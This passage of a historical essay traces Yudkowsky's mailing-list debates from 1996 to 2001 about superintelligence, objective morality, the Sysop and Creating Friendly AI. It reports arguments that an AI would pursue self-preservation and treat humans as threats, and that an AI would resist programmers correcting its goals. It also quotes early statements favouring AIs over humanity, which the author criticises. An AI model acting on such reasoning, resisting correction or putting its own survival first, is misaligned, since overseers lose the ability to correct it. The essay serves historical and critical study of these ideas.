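He didn't worry, partly because he trusted the Powers. "The Powers will be ethical," he told Freeman, and said he was more certain of it than of the sun rising tomorrow. On 2 December he wrote that whether they would be ethical was a "post-Singularity" problem, and that all anyone needed to know for now was that the answer was "of course".

Yudkowsky gave his reasons the next day. He thought that any mind which questioned all its goals would arrive at the idea of the Meaning of Life, the self-justifying goal he hadn't been able to find himself. He compared this goal to the First Cause, reasoning that a cause that depends on nothing else can't depend on who is looking at it, and that the same was true of a goal that depends on no other goal. So if our lives have objective meaning, "the Powers will know that". If they don't, then "ethically speaking" he didn't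 care whether we got "ground up for spare atoms". He believed our lives do have meaning, and said that this belief was "not all faith, but the rest is unpublished".

He concluded from this that programmers shouldn't build in anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because such rules might backfire badly by making it harder for a Power to find the truth.

Even if moral truths exist and a superintelligence would find them, it would still have to act on them, and the argument depends most on this premise. A mind could know that killing people is wrong, as it knows the distance to the Moon, and still do whatever its design makes it do. Yudkowsky partly saw this, writing that the outcome depended on whether the Meaning could "override built-in goals", but he then concluded that the Powers would be ethical anyway.

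The other half of the argument is also weak. Parents don't usually need proof that every possible mind would value their children before they object to someone killing those children. Even if nothing has objective meaning, people still care about things, and extinction is still a loss to them.

The argument explains some of his more alarming remarks. In January 1999 a subscriber, J. R. Molloy, suggested that a sane AI would threaten humanity more than an insane one, because human cultures are insane. Yudkowsky replied that if it was really that bad, "I'm going to side with the AIs", though he thought humans had got a few things right. In July 1999 another subscriber, Paul, complained that many AI researchers did not have people's best interests in mind. Yudkowsky asked Paul to count him among them, since he had "openly declared that my first allegiance is not to humanity". If morality is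 objective, his allegiance was to morality, whether or not that turned out well for humanity.

By March 1999 Yudkowsky was much less sure that the chances were good, and he called our treatment by the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He still wanted to hurry, because he thought the coinflip gave humanity ten times the chance of all the other happy outcomes combined. Billy Brown also expected a fast takeoff, but he thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving advanced technology even without an early AI. Yudkowsky had lost most of his confidence in the moral argument, and he now had to rely on the threat of nanowar to justify a plan he had formed before nanowar worried him much.

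### Passivity, enhancement and control

Sandberg worried from the start that if nothing people did beforehand affected how a Power behaved, they might as well sit and wait for it. In December 1996 another subscriber, Peter McCluskey, said the Singularity motivated him because one person might make the difference between a future of friendly beings and one of hostile beings. Sandberg guessed that the idea of individuals changing the entire future would instead frighten 95% of people, and that most of them would ask their politicians to make sure it never happened.

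Yudkowsky found it "truly fantastic" that anyone could read about the Singularity and then do nothing. But a professor he knew read the essay "Staring Into the Singularity", liked it, and talked about retiring. Yudkowsky admitted defeat in an August 1997 post called *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*. Rick Knight, another reader, reported "a well of apathy building inside of me" and blamed Yudkowsky for implicitly forbidding him to imagine what came next.

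Sandberg distinguished passive optimism, the belief that things will get better anyway, from dynamic optimism, the belief that people can make them better. He suggested telling people that they could determine which kind of Singularity they got. A small elite with nanotechnology might transcend and leave everyone else behind. All minds might merge into one, or many new kinds of beings might appear. Events might also unfold without anyone trying to control them. He thought individual choices would make each of these outcomes more or less likely. On that view, people could change c, which weakens the case for hurrying even if nanotechnology is dangerous.

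Some people wanted to use that influence to keep humans in charge. Paul had been promoting intelligence amplification instead of AI, and felt this put him in the minority on the list. The case for amplification is that people already know roughly what humans are like, while an AI could have any goals. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted humans even less than AIs, because evolution had made them selfish and corruptible.

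Den Otter agreed with him about humans but drew a different conclusion. In March 1999 den Otter wrote that any Power other than yourself is an unacceptable threat, because you can't predict what it will do and are completely at its mercy. His argument requires only that a hostile AI is possible, since nobody can rule one out beforehand or do anything about it afterwards. He concluded that a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until they could become a Power themselves, and should go to Mars if nanowar came in the meantime.

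Den Otter also thought Yudkowsky was wrong to fear nanotechnology more than the Powers. Nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and comparing it with the Powers was like comparing monkeys with God. This judgment has aged better than Yudkowsky's. Den Otter's remedy has an obvious flaw, which is that everyone else has the same reason to stop him. Yudkowsky doubted that it would work even for someone purely selfish. He put the chance that some humans would transcend with their selves intact while the rest died at "effectively zero", because he assumed that anyone whose self survived wouldn't kill off other people. That seems optimistic about people, especially for Yudkowsky.

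### Otter vs. Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and den Otter had traded very long posts in 1999 until the discussion stopped for no particular reason. Yudkowsky reopened it on 12 March 2000 in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), arguing that den Otter had nothing to gain from uploading first. If some force pushes every sufficiently advanced mind towards the same ultimate goals, nobody can do anything about it, and it will act on an uploaded den Otter as surely as on an AI. If there is no such force, programmers can build a mind with "momentum", which follows its instructions because it has no reason to do anything else. The instructions could be to protect everyone, which was the job of his proposed "Sysop", and to let den Otter upload as well.

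Yudkowsky was now far less certain than in 1996, but he hadn't given up on objective morality. The next day he wrote that above some level of intelligence, higher than any modern human's, a mind can see which moral decisions are objectively correct. He expected that goals, if they converge at all, would behave like facts. He also wrote that if he and den Otter were superintelligent and an objective third mind decided that they needed killing, "we would agree and commit suicide."

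Den Otter thought this was backwards. He argued that, as far as anyone knew, goals always depended on who held them, and that objective morality was as speculative as the tooth fairy. He thought survival was a better guide to how a superintelligence would behave. A mind must stay alive to pursue any goal, he reasoned, and that requires control over its surroundings, which other intelligent beings reduce. Any mind with goals would therefore treat people as threats to manage or remove. He thought a mind without a self or any bias would "just sit there and do nothing".

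Yudkowsky replied that den Otter was projecting evolved instincts onto something that hadn't evolved. He saw no more reason for an AI to favour itself than to favour "some quark somewhere". He also argued that a subgoal can't overrule the goal it serves, so an AI that wants to survive in order to protect people has no reason to kill them to survive. But he conceded that destroying humans because they threaten "the goal of manufacturing shoes" might be valid logic. Den Otter's argument therefore applies to an AI with almost any goal except the right one, and the dispute is over whether programmers can specify the right goal and make it last.

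Yudkowsky put the chance of success at 30%, against 0.1% for uploading. The 0.1% came from den Otter's imagined group of a thousand people, of whom Yudkowsky thought only one could win. When den Otter asked about the 30%, Yudkowsky admitted he had pulled it "out of thin air". He then defended a range of 10% to 70%, arguing that anyone who went below 10% was claiming knowledge nobody had. But ignorance doesn't guarantee a 10% chance, since someone who knows nothing about a safe has a much smaller chance than that of guessing its six-digit code.

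Yudkowsky also compared what den Otter stood to gain from AI and from uploading, measured in particles of matter to compute with. He gave den Otter a 10% to 70% chance of getting 10⁴⁷ particles through AI, and a 0.0000001% to 0.1% chance of getting 10⁵⁶ through uploading. On expected particles alone, uploading is better even at its lowest odds, since a billionth of 10⁵⁶ is 10⁴⁷. To favor AI, Yudkowsky needed the further claim that a thousand times as much mass doesn't bring a thousand times as much fun. This is plausible for humans, but den Otter said that you'd have to be a superintelligence to know.

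Yudkowsky had also considered a compromise, in which an AI would pause before it could discover an objective morality, upload everyone, give them a few thousand subjective millennia to enjoy themselves, and then carry on. He rejected the idea because the AI would want to be sure it was doing the right thing, and would keep upgrading itself until it was sure. Den Otter compared this search for certainty to chasing the horizon.

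### What Yudkowsky said later

By December 2004 Yudkowsky was calling his belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake. He explained the mistake at length in a series of essays in September 2008. The essays are recollections, and he wrote in them that he couldn't stand to read his old posts.

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that his faith in technology first weakened in 1997 or 1998, when people argued that nanotechnology would be easy to defend against. When some of them talked about impenetrable diamond walls, he answered that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and realised for the first time that the whole species was at risk. He was already posting about gray goo in 1996, so he must have known of the danger earlier, even if he hadn't taken it fully seriously. The rest of his account fits the archive well. He remembered deciding to pursue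 AI at full speed, as he had always planned, "but now, with a different reason".

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) restates the moral argument in terms of expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If p is the chance that life has meaning, the case for building a superintelligence is

p × (value of building − value of not building) + (1 − p) × 0

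If life is meaningless, nothing matters, so the second term is zero and Yudkowsky had thought he could ignore that possibility. He now thought the argument had more flaws than he could count. For one, he had assumed without noticing that whatever reasoning would compel any mind to act is what humans mean by "right". In another of the essays, he asked where a superintelligence would get its procedure for discovering morality if the programmers couldn't write one into it at the start.

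In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky dated his full change of mind to some time after 2002. He had been writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen, and saw that the effect, evolution and human intelligence each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Such a process can steer towards any outcome, whether or not that outcome is good.

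He concluded that his AI design from 1997 would "definitely, no two ways about it, pointlessly wipe out the human species" by turning everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. The reason may be an idea in his 1996 posts, that a Power could sensibly adopt the interim goal of finding the Meaning of Life. More tools would always help a mind that is still looking for its real goal, but it would have no particular need to keep people around.

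In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated AI online with More, Sandberg and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate, and its writer places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp". Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with today's opaque methods would kill everyone, even if it didn't hate people, because it would want their atoms for something else. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to his demand for perfect safety. Max More stressed the risk of not using AI, since everyone is already dying of old age and AI could help. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to den Otter in March 2000, when he cited the 150,000 people who die every day.

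In July 1999, Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea that anyone could keep him from writing an AI for forty years. In 2026, he was proposing a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules.

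## From the list to SL4 and the Singularity Institute, 1999 to 2001

In March 1999 Yudkowsky put the chance that the Powers would treat people well at only 50%, but he still wanted to hurry. A few weeks later he set up a mailing list for people who already agreed with him about hurrying and wanted to get to work.

### The Singularitarian list

Yudkowsky announced the new list to the Extropians on 5 April in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999). He called the Extropians list the new list's "original parent" and described it, at its best, as a group of very intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But he kept hearing three complaints about it: that people didn't talk enough about what to do now, that none of them had the resources to do anything, and that too many posts were poor.

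Yudkowsky hoped to solve the second problem by attracting rich people. The first priority was a list that Internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers could stand to read, even if they had only a slight interest in the Singularity. He approved every subscriber himself. Singularitarians seemed to him "rather oversupplied with brains relative to money", so he expected to let in any interested millionaire. Enthusiasts who could offer only spare time would have to meet the strictest standards of intelligence, netiquette and "general cluefulness".

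Most posts were supposed to be announcements. A member could publish an article, someone could respond, and the author could reply once. After that, they had to take the argument back to the Extropians list or wait a week and write a counter-article of equal quality. Anyone who wanted to write "Singularitarians believe" first had to hold a vote and get at least 80% support. Yudkowsky called the list "not moderated", apparently because he screened members rather than individual posts.

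He also banned "philosophy, ethics, and morality", along with any discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle. Members could still briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action, or mention principles worth popularising. The ban probably saved a lot of time, but it also made it hard to ask whether a slower approach would improve on even odds, a practical question for people trying to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible".

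Lyle Burkhead, an Extropian, noticed that the charter would work for almost any goal. On 12 April he posted *LIST: the Gooies* (1999), which copies much of Yudkowsky's text but replaces the Singularity with gray goo. Burkhead's "Gooies" would pool their time, brains, influence and money to destroy the universe, and would discuss AI programs "designed to be evil and uncontrollable".

The parody came out the day after the list opened. In the list's charter, Yudkowsky gave the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th, 1999", but 11 March was a Thursday. 11 April was a Sunday, and in his announcement he asked people not to post until then. The error stayed on the list's web page, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page about the organisation Yudkowsky later co-founded, repeats it.

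### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999), Yudkowsky asked the Extropians how their own institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had started. He asked how many founders they had, where their first money came from, how they found volunteers and when they became nonprofits. He was sure everyone could guess why he was asking, but told them not to take it "as a promise or anything".

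Sixteen days later, subscribers to the Singularitarian list learned of a document called "Creating the Singularity", which Yudkowsky released to the Extropians on 1 January 2000 as "The Plan to Singularity". It was 403K long and covered topics ranging from patents to the board of directors. Its longest section discussed what to do if nanotechnology came first.

Yudkowsky assumed that no single project could raise enough money to build something as complex as a mind. He therefore planned to have volunteers write the core of the AI as open-source software, and then to create an industry around it. He wanted to sell AI as a tool for programmers rather than as a replacement for human experts, because that promise had failed so often. He argued that people have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex" for code, so a human programmer is like a blind painter. Information technology made up half of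 American capital spending, and he thought companies would adopt anything that made software much cheaper to write. They would then improve the AI for their own profit, and the Singularitarians could use the improvements in the seed AI.

The plan also needed a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" to fund the first prototype and, at the end, the seed AI. Yudkowsky expected it to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. He thought foundation grants might be the best source of money at first, with Silicon Valley millionaires providing most of it later.

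He planned mostly to avoid public attention. He thought the easiest and safest path was one where politicians did not interfere, the Singularity did not become a television fad, and opponents of technology were busy worrying about something else, though he admitted this was probably impossible. If new laws made the work too inconvenient in the United States, the open-source project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

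On the same day he published *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which changed the meaning of "Singularitarian" from someone who believes in the Singularity to someone who works to bring it about. He excluded people who wanted a private Singularity, such as anyone who hoped to be the first upload and leave the rest of humanity behind. That fits den Otter's plan, although Yudkowsky didn't name him. Someone who thought the Singularity would exterminate humanity could still be a Singularitarian, as long as they expected to die too.

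### SL4

The first message on SL4, another of Yudkowsky's mailing lists, is from 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had invented to measure how much future technology a person can take calmly. The scale runs from level 0, for people comfortable with the technology around them, to level 4, for those comfortable with the Singularity. The Foresight Institute told readers in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* that they had probably found their level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones flaky.

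People soon began using the levels to describe whatever fascinated them. In October 2000 Yudkowsky objected that he had meant the levels to measure what no longer shocked them. Someone at level 2 should be able to think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at about minus 3 because pyramids could still impress them.

According to an early subscriber's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Yudkowsky thought most people couldn't think coherently about technology too many levels up the scale from what they knew, and he started SL4 for coherent discussion of the most shocking ideas. The memoir was written much later, but its account fits the list's name.

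The early messages were less exotic. In March 2000 a subscriber named Patrick forwarded a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that self-replicating machines or organisms could cause "something like extinction" within two generations, and that a single malicious person might be enough. Yudkowsky had been warning the Extropians about much the same danger, but he wanted to work faster, whereas Joy could imagine a day when he would be morally obliged to stop his work. The first reply came three weeks later from the head of a software company, who recommended the kind of technology his company was developing.

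In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), Yudkowsky called SL4 a moderated "topic focus" list, as opposed to a "free speech" list. SL4 gave priority to advanced topics over "rehashing the basics". The Extropians also discouraged newcomers from reopening basic questions, but their conversation could turn to any subject. *Extropians By Subject* lists threads from August 2000 on soy, Burning Man and bigfoot. Relations between the two lists stayed friendly, and the Extropy Institute lent SL4 its server for the 2002 chat.

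SL4 also allowed the questions that Yudkowsky had banned from the Singularitarian list. By October 2000 he was using it to discuss "Friendly AI" (his name for AI with goals designed to be benevolent) with Ben Goertzel of the AI company Webmind. Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that would get smarter slowly while taking part in the human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that "it makes sense to overdesign for that scenario". The second argument is better because a design that would be safe in a fast takeoff should be more than safe enough in a slow one, so nobody has to settle how fast an AI would grow.

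### The institute and its reception

On 18 May 2000 Yudkowsky released a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", his 1998 page on the seed AI. He had hurried to publish it in time for a Foresight Institute gathering. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," he told the Extropians, but he added that what he had published was "only the beginning".

The new theory changed his strategy, though no one had yet built a working seed AI. He had based "The Plan to Singularity" on the belief that no single project had the resources to build a mind. He now thought that a seed AI might need far fewer, so a small private team could design one without open-source volunteers or a whole industry. On 1 September, eight months after publishing the plan, he marked large parts of it as obsolete, but he kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.

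The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was by then about a month old. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from the Extropians list, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. Some later accounts date the founding to 22 July 2000, but the institute's own page, as Timelines quotes it, is better evidence and dates the incorporation to 27 July. The institute's first tax form gives only "July 2000". On that form the founders gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". They incorporated it in Georgia as a nonprofit. At first all its money came from individual donors, not from the foundation grants Yudkowsky had hoped for.

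The Extropians don't seem to have paid much attention at first. None of the subject lines for August 2000 mentions the institute, though several are about Yudkowsky's name. The discussion that followed, at the start of September, began with a question about what to call people like him. Someone on the Singularitarian list had asked for a vote between "Singularitarians" and "Singularians", and John Grigg suggested "Eliezerarians". "Wash out your mouth with soap, Grigg!" Yudkowsky answered. "This is not a cult." He said he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. When the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick proposed "Vernans", after Vinge, Yudkowsky replied that the people didn't matter, only the event. He added that if his own "sacred words" turned out to be wrong, "out I go with last week's dishwater."

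The next day, Natasha Vita-More asked whether the institute meant to do research on the Singularity and ways of dealing with it, or to "exercise a belief system". She worried that making the Singularity into a belief would detract from the enormous field of study it could become.

"Neither," Yudkowsky wrote. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He said that people should debate to decide what to do, not to show off "how uncertain you're pretending to be". He also said that he and his colleagues knew their course was significantly more promising than any other, and that time was valuable. A little over two hours later, Brian Atkins added that John Smart, who ran a website about the Singularity, was working on the "other stuff", including research and publicity.

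Yudkowsky was right that people have to act before they are certain, and he could believe without contradiction that his plan was the best available even if its chances were poor. But in March he had told den Otter that his 30% chance of success came "out of thin air", and six months later he was treating uncertainty as a pose. Vita-More's question was reasonable, and his reply of "neither" did not address her worry about narrowing the field.

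The institute's supporters also had a moral argument for speed. In October a poster calculated that if the Extropy Institute brought the Singularity forward by four days, donations to it would save six lives for every ten dollars, far more than the Red Cross could. A subscriber called Samantha, whom Brian Atkins quoted in his reply, hoped this was "tongue in cheek" and said it was not at all clear that reaching the Singularity would save billions of lives rather than destroy them. The calculation assumes a good outcome, because if the Singularity killed everyone, bringing it forward by four days would mean that everyone would die four days sooner.

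### The Sysop and Eugene Leitl

In 2000, Yudkowsky's idea of a good outcome was a superintelligence called the Sysop. The word is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer system and decides what its users can do. The Sysop would run the basic rules of the physical world in roughly that way. It would let people live as they liked but stop them from using nanotechnology to kill anyone else.

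Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, thought this was "hot air" and sent Yudkowsky a list of technical questions, which Yudkowsky answered one by one on 18 September. Leitl asked how one piece of code could formally predict what another would do, especially while an AI was rewriting itself. Yudkowsky said he didn't need formal predictions. Nobody can calculate how every molecule in a skyscraper will behave, or define exactly where skyscrapers begin, but anyone can tell a skyscraper from a hut. In the same way, he thought programmers could build an AI "right smack in the middle of 'friendly space'" and ignore the doubtful cases at the edges.

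The skyscraper analogy helps with vague definitions, but it doesn't address Leitl's question about change. Unlike a skyscraper, an AI that rewrites itself thousands of times could start in the middle of friendly space and end up outside it, so its programmers would need some reason to believe that it won't.

Leitl also asked how human programmers could manage the complexity of a seed AI unless they evolved part of it by generating random variations and keeping the best. Yudkowsky called evolution intelligent design with the intelligence set to zero. "If I happen to have a seed AI lying around," he asked, why should it test unintelligent mutations when it could test intelligent ones? This may be a good reason for a seed AI not to use evolution to design its successors, but Leitl had asked how people would build the first one.

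Leitl asked what would happen when one part of a very large Sysop disagreed with another's decision. Light takes hours to cross the solar system and years to reach the nearest stars, so the parts would have to act before they could consult each other. Yudkowsky didn't expect them to have conflicting motives, any more than he expected them to discover different laws of arithmetic. That seems fair if every part has the same goals, but two parts with the same goals and different information can still make incompatible decisions. For example, two honest bank branches can each approve a withdrawal from an account that has enough money for only one.

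Yudkowsky gave a better answer when Leitl asked how much computation the Sysop would need to examine every possible future of society and choose the best. He had never proposed that. He wanted a Sysop that was friendly and preserved individual rights, which doesn't require working out the best future for people. He thought a world with such a Sysop was the best he himself could try to create.

By the end, Leitl was "getting sick" of hearing how wonderful the Sysop would be, and Yudkowsky was getting sick of Leitl's attitude. Yudkowsky wrote that Leitl had no duty to convince him of anything, and that he expected "the same courtesy". But Yudkowsky was proposing an AI that would set the rules for everyone, including Leitl, so people had good grounds to ask him for an explanation, even if most researchers wouldn't owe one.

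On 1 October Yudkowsky posted a list that sorted nine subscribers into "GOOD" and "EVIL". He put himself, Hanson and Finney under "GOOD", and Leitl, den Otter and J. R. Molloy under "EVIL". A subscriber called Emlyn was "underwhelmed" and guessed that a Sysop would sort people in the same way, which would be a "bummer" for anyone it judged evil. The list may have been a joke. Yudkowsky can't have sorted people simply by whether they agreed with him, since Hanson and Finney had both argued against him at length.

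Leitl did expect a Singularity, and wrote on 4 October that it would most likely happen slightly after 2020 and that he would be genuinely surprised if it hadn't happened by 2050. He thought people could at best delay it, but that the initial conditions affected how it would begin. If they didn't, he wrote, "all we can do is lean back, and watch the pretty pyrotechnics". Yudkowsky had told den Otter in 1998 that initial conditions mattered much less than outside factors. By 2000 he was trying to design the initial conditions, so he and Leitl disagreed mainly about whether anyone could do it well enough.

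### Creating Friendly AI

*SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001), which Yudkowsky posted on 8 April, told the Extropians that donations to the institute were now tax-deductible. Ten days later he released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), his fullest attempt to explain how to give an AI good goals. The finished version of 15 June is nearly 280 pages long, including a glossary of more than forty pages. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Drexler thought the institute had begun to fill in one of the largest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future.

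Yudkowsky made friendliness the AI's highest goal. The AI would value everything else, including its own survival and self-improvement, only as a means to that goal. He had already used this idea against den Otter in March 2000.

He also tried to address the risk that the programmers would describe the highest goal wrongly. If the AI takes their words as the definition of its goal, it has a reason to stop them from correcting a mistake, because a corrected AI would do less of what the original words require. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to take the words as evidence of what the programmers were trying to describe. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that they made a serious mistake, it has a reason to let them check, and it can treat a correction as better evidence.

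This was an advance on trusting that a Power would discover the right goals for itself. It also took human error seriously, which Yudkowsky had rarely done in 1996. But the AI has no reason to accept its programmers' corrections unless it already cares about what they meant, so they have to get that part right first.

In two years Yudkowsky had gone from banning ethics on his own mailing list to writing a book-length work on how to build a benevolent mind. The institute was also beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects, according to *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an announcement published by the Foresight Institute. This was a sensible precaution, since another project might build a superintelligence first, but the institute still intended to build the first transhuman AI itself. In July 2001 it began developing Flare, a programming language from "The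 Plan to Singularity", but cancelled the project in 2003.

Yudkowsky hadn't given up on objective morality either. On 19 April 2001, the day after the draft came out, he revised *The Singularitarian Principles*. He recalled in it that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be "super-ethical", and that its ethics would look to humans like kindness and love. He still thought the first part was "probably true" but now marked the second "unknown". He hoped for a future of endless growth for every human being, unless it turned out to conflict with "the ultimate good".
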